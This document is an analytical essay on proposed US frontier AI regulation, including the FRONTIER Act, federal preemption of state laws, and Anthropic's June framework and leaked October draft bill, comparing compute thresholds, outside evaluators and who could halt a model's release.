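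The most disputed part of the draft was a three-year freeze on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models (quoted in eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*). This is a form of preemption, in which a federal law prevents states from making or enforcing their own laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan had already drawn significant criticism for the idea. Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

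The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower but has no end date. States could not set their own requirements for developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets.

The House referred the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) to two committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan. The bill does not seem to have got much further. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) wrote on 30 November that American AI legislation had largely stalled. Bills expire at the end of a Congress, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce this one unless it becomes law by 3 January 2027. The Great American AI Act as a whole appears to have remained a draft.

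Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, following the midterm elections. That makes a federal law more likely, but President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto one.

### From disclosure to permission

Anthropic supported the state transparency laws in 2025 and early 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explains that nobody knew in earlier years exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have created paperwork and missed the real dangers. He thinks Claude Mythos Preview settled the question, and that the government should now treat frontier models somewhat like aircraft.

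Under his plan, a qualified outside body would test each model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could block or reverse the release. The tester could be a public agency or a private organisation that the government authorised and inspected.

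Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) sets the compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. To be covered, a company would also need more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in research spending. The spending criterion would bring in a well-funded laboratory with no products. Anthropic accepted that a threshold based on capability might be needed later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

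OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a release, and calls Anthropic's answer sharply different.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, describes an unfinished 37-page text that never names the company, has an empty findings section and leaves some penalties blank. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, confirmed that the company had shared the draft with a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes him calling it a translation of the June framework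 into legislative language.

The draft keeps much of the framework, including the 10^25 threshold, and requires outside evaluators to grade models every 180 days. But it greatly weakens the power to block a model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court in Washington, which could suspend the model for an initial 45 days. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

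Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the court would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objects that nothing requires the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The court needs to consider both to calculate expected harm, but the draft requires it to consider only the harm from an order, which favours the company.

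The evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects the evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. But Hashim says the draft's rules on company security, containment failures and automated AI research are better than the FRONTIER Act's.

Anthropic has a reasonable motive for wanting a court involved. An official who can act alone to stop a product could use that power to punish a company for its politics. Amodei's June essay asked for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The FRONTIER Act addresses the same problem by letting the Secretary act first and giving the company a hearing within weeks. This order seems better when waiting could be dangerous.

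An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). After several days of criticism, Cimino said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

On 30 November Amodei set out five principles for legislation:

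- risk assessments;
- testing and auditing;
- evaluators who work inside companies with access like an employee's;
- speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement;
- pacing the development of frontier models.

The last two go well beyond misuse. In remarks Mowshowitz quotes, he also wanted federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. This clearly departs from the October draft's preemption, but it is an outline without statutory wording. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

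### Who gains from the rules

When Amodei's June essay appeared, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Yann LeCun had already accused the company of such regulatory capture in 2025. Large companies can spread the cost of lawyers and testers over more sales, so even rules that apply equally to everyone can protect them from smaller rivals.

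The thresholds address much of this concern. The FRONTIER Act's most expensive duties apply only once a company has spent $10 billion in three years, so they would hardly affect a start-up. They would be a greater burden for a company that had just crossed that line than for the market leaders, but the leaders' advantage would probably be small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

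Anthropic's October draft was softer than the existing bill on blocking models and licensing evaluators. This points to a different kind of capture from the one in LeCun's theory, under which Anthropic would push for harsher rules than Congress had in mind. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks Anthropic worries more that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic than that the government might be unable to enforce them against everyone. Lawmakers who rely on a company for technical advice should therefore worry at least as much about loopholes as about excessive strictness.

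### Whether the government could judge

Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information they need to make complicated trade-offs. The Institute for Security and Technology says that most of what OpenAI's plan depends on does not exist yet, including the thresholds and the organisations that would assess companies.

The FRONTIER Act takes the usual approach of having private specialists do the technical work under government supervision. The government would need fewer experts, but it would still have to tell good assessors from bad ones, and the Secretary would have to judge an emergency within days. CAISI already tests models, so officials would start with some experience. The June draft's $100 million a year would have paid for about 50 laboratory trials like the one in 2025, but the FRONTIER Act contains no such funding.

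### What would happen to state protections

In June, Anthropic told Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). After the October leak, Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing institute, argued that a federal law that overrides many state safety laws should at least be able to change over time.

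In a joint article quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan reply that the most advanced systems "are built in one state and used in all 50". Their later bill would also leave states free to protect children and to enforce general consumer, privacy and criminal law. State attorneys general could receive companies' reports and sue under the federal rules. Replacing the states' own rules with these looks reasonable in the long run, since the federal rules are mostly stricter.

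The FRONTIER Act appears to weaken oversight in its first year. It sets no later starting date for preemption, so state duties would apparently lapse as soon as the bill became law. Large developers would have a year to publish a federal safety framework, and the government would have 180 days to set up its incident reporting system. In the meantime, companies could drop practices that California already requires. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement begins.

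### Models beyond the law's reach

Another common objection is that American rules would slow American companies while Chinese companies continued. Anthropic used a similar argument in February, when it dropped its promise to pause training. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei now replies that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei backs three bills intended to restrain China, including one on chip security, and Mowshowitz supports them too.

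That may address the fear of losing a race, but it does little about misuse. The FRONTIER Act covers foreign companies that operate in American commerce, but not copies of their models that people have already downloaded. Some open-weight models may not count as frontier models. Training a model that used only 50 billion of its parameters for each token on 30 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below Anthropic's threshold and less than a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. Specialised biological models would also be exempt, since both thresholds apply only to general-purpose models.

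The gap would probably grow. The Under Secretary could raise the FRONTIER Act's compute threshold but never lower it. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every nine months, as it once did in image recognition, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP when the bill became law would take only 2.5 × 10^25 by the time the first licensed assessments were due. States could no longer set a lower threshold of their own for the duties that the federal law had taken over.

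### Before release or after harm

All three American proposals below could stop a model before it causes harm, which the state laws cannot do. They differ in whether someone must examine the model before its public release.

| Proposal | Compute line | Outside assessment | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 FLOP | At least every six months, for very large developers | Secretary of Commerce |
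| Anthropic's framework, June | 10^25 FLOP | Mandatory tests, which could block a release | The government |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October | 10^25 FLOP | Every 180 days | A federal court |

A developer could release several models in the six months between regular reports under the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic, for example, released Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. An assessor who decided that new abilities had made an earlier finding wrong would have to report this within seven days, but by then the developer could already have published the model's weights.

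Amodei's June plan fits the expected-harm argument best, because the developer can still withhold the model when it is tested. It also depends most on the quality of the tests. Anthropic did not state what score would have put Mythos 5.2 over its higher biology threshold. A regulator with the power to block a release would need to set such a score in advance and decide whether a model with an unclear result can be released.
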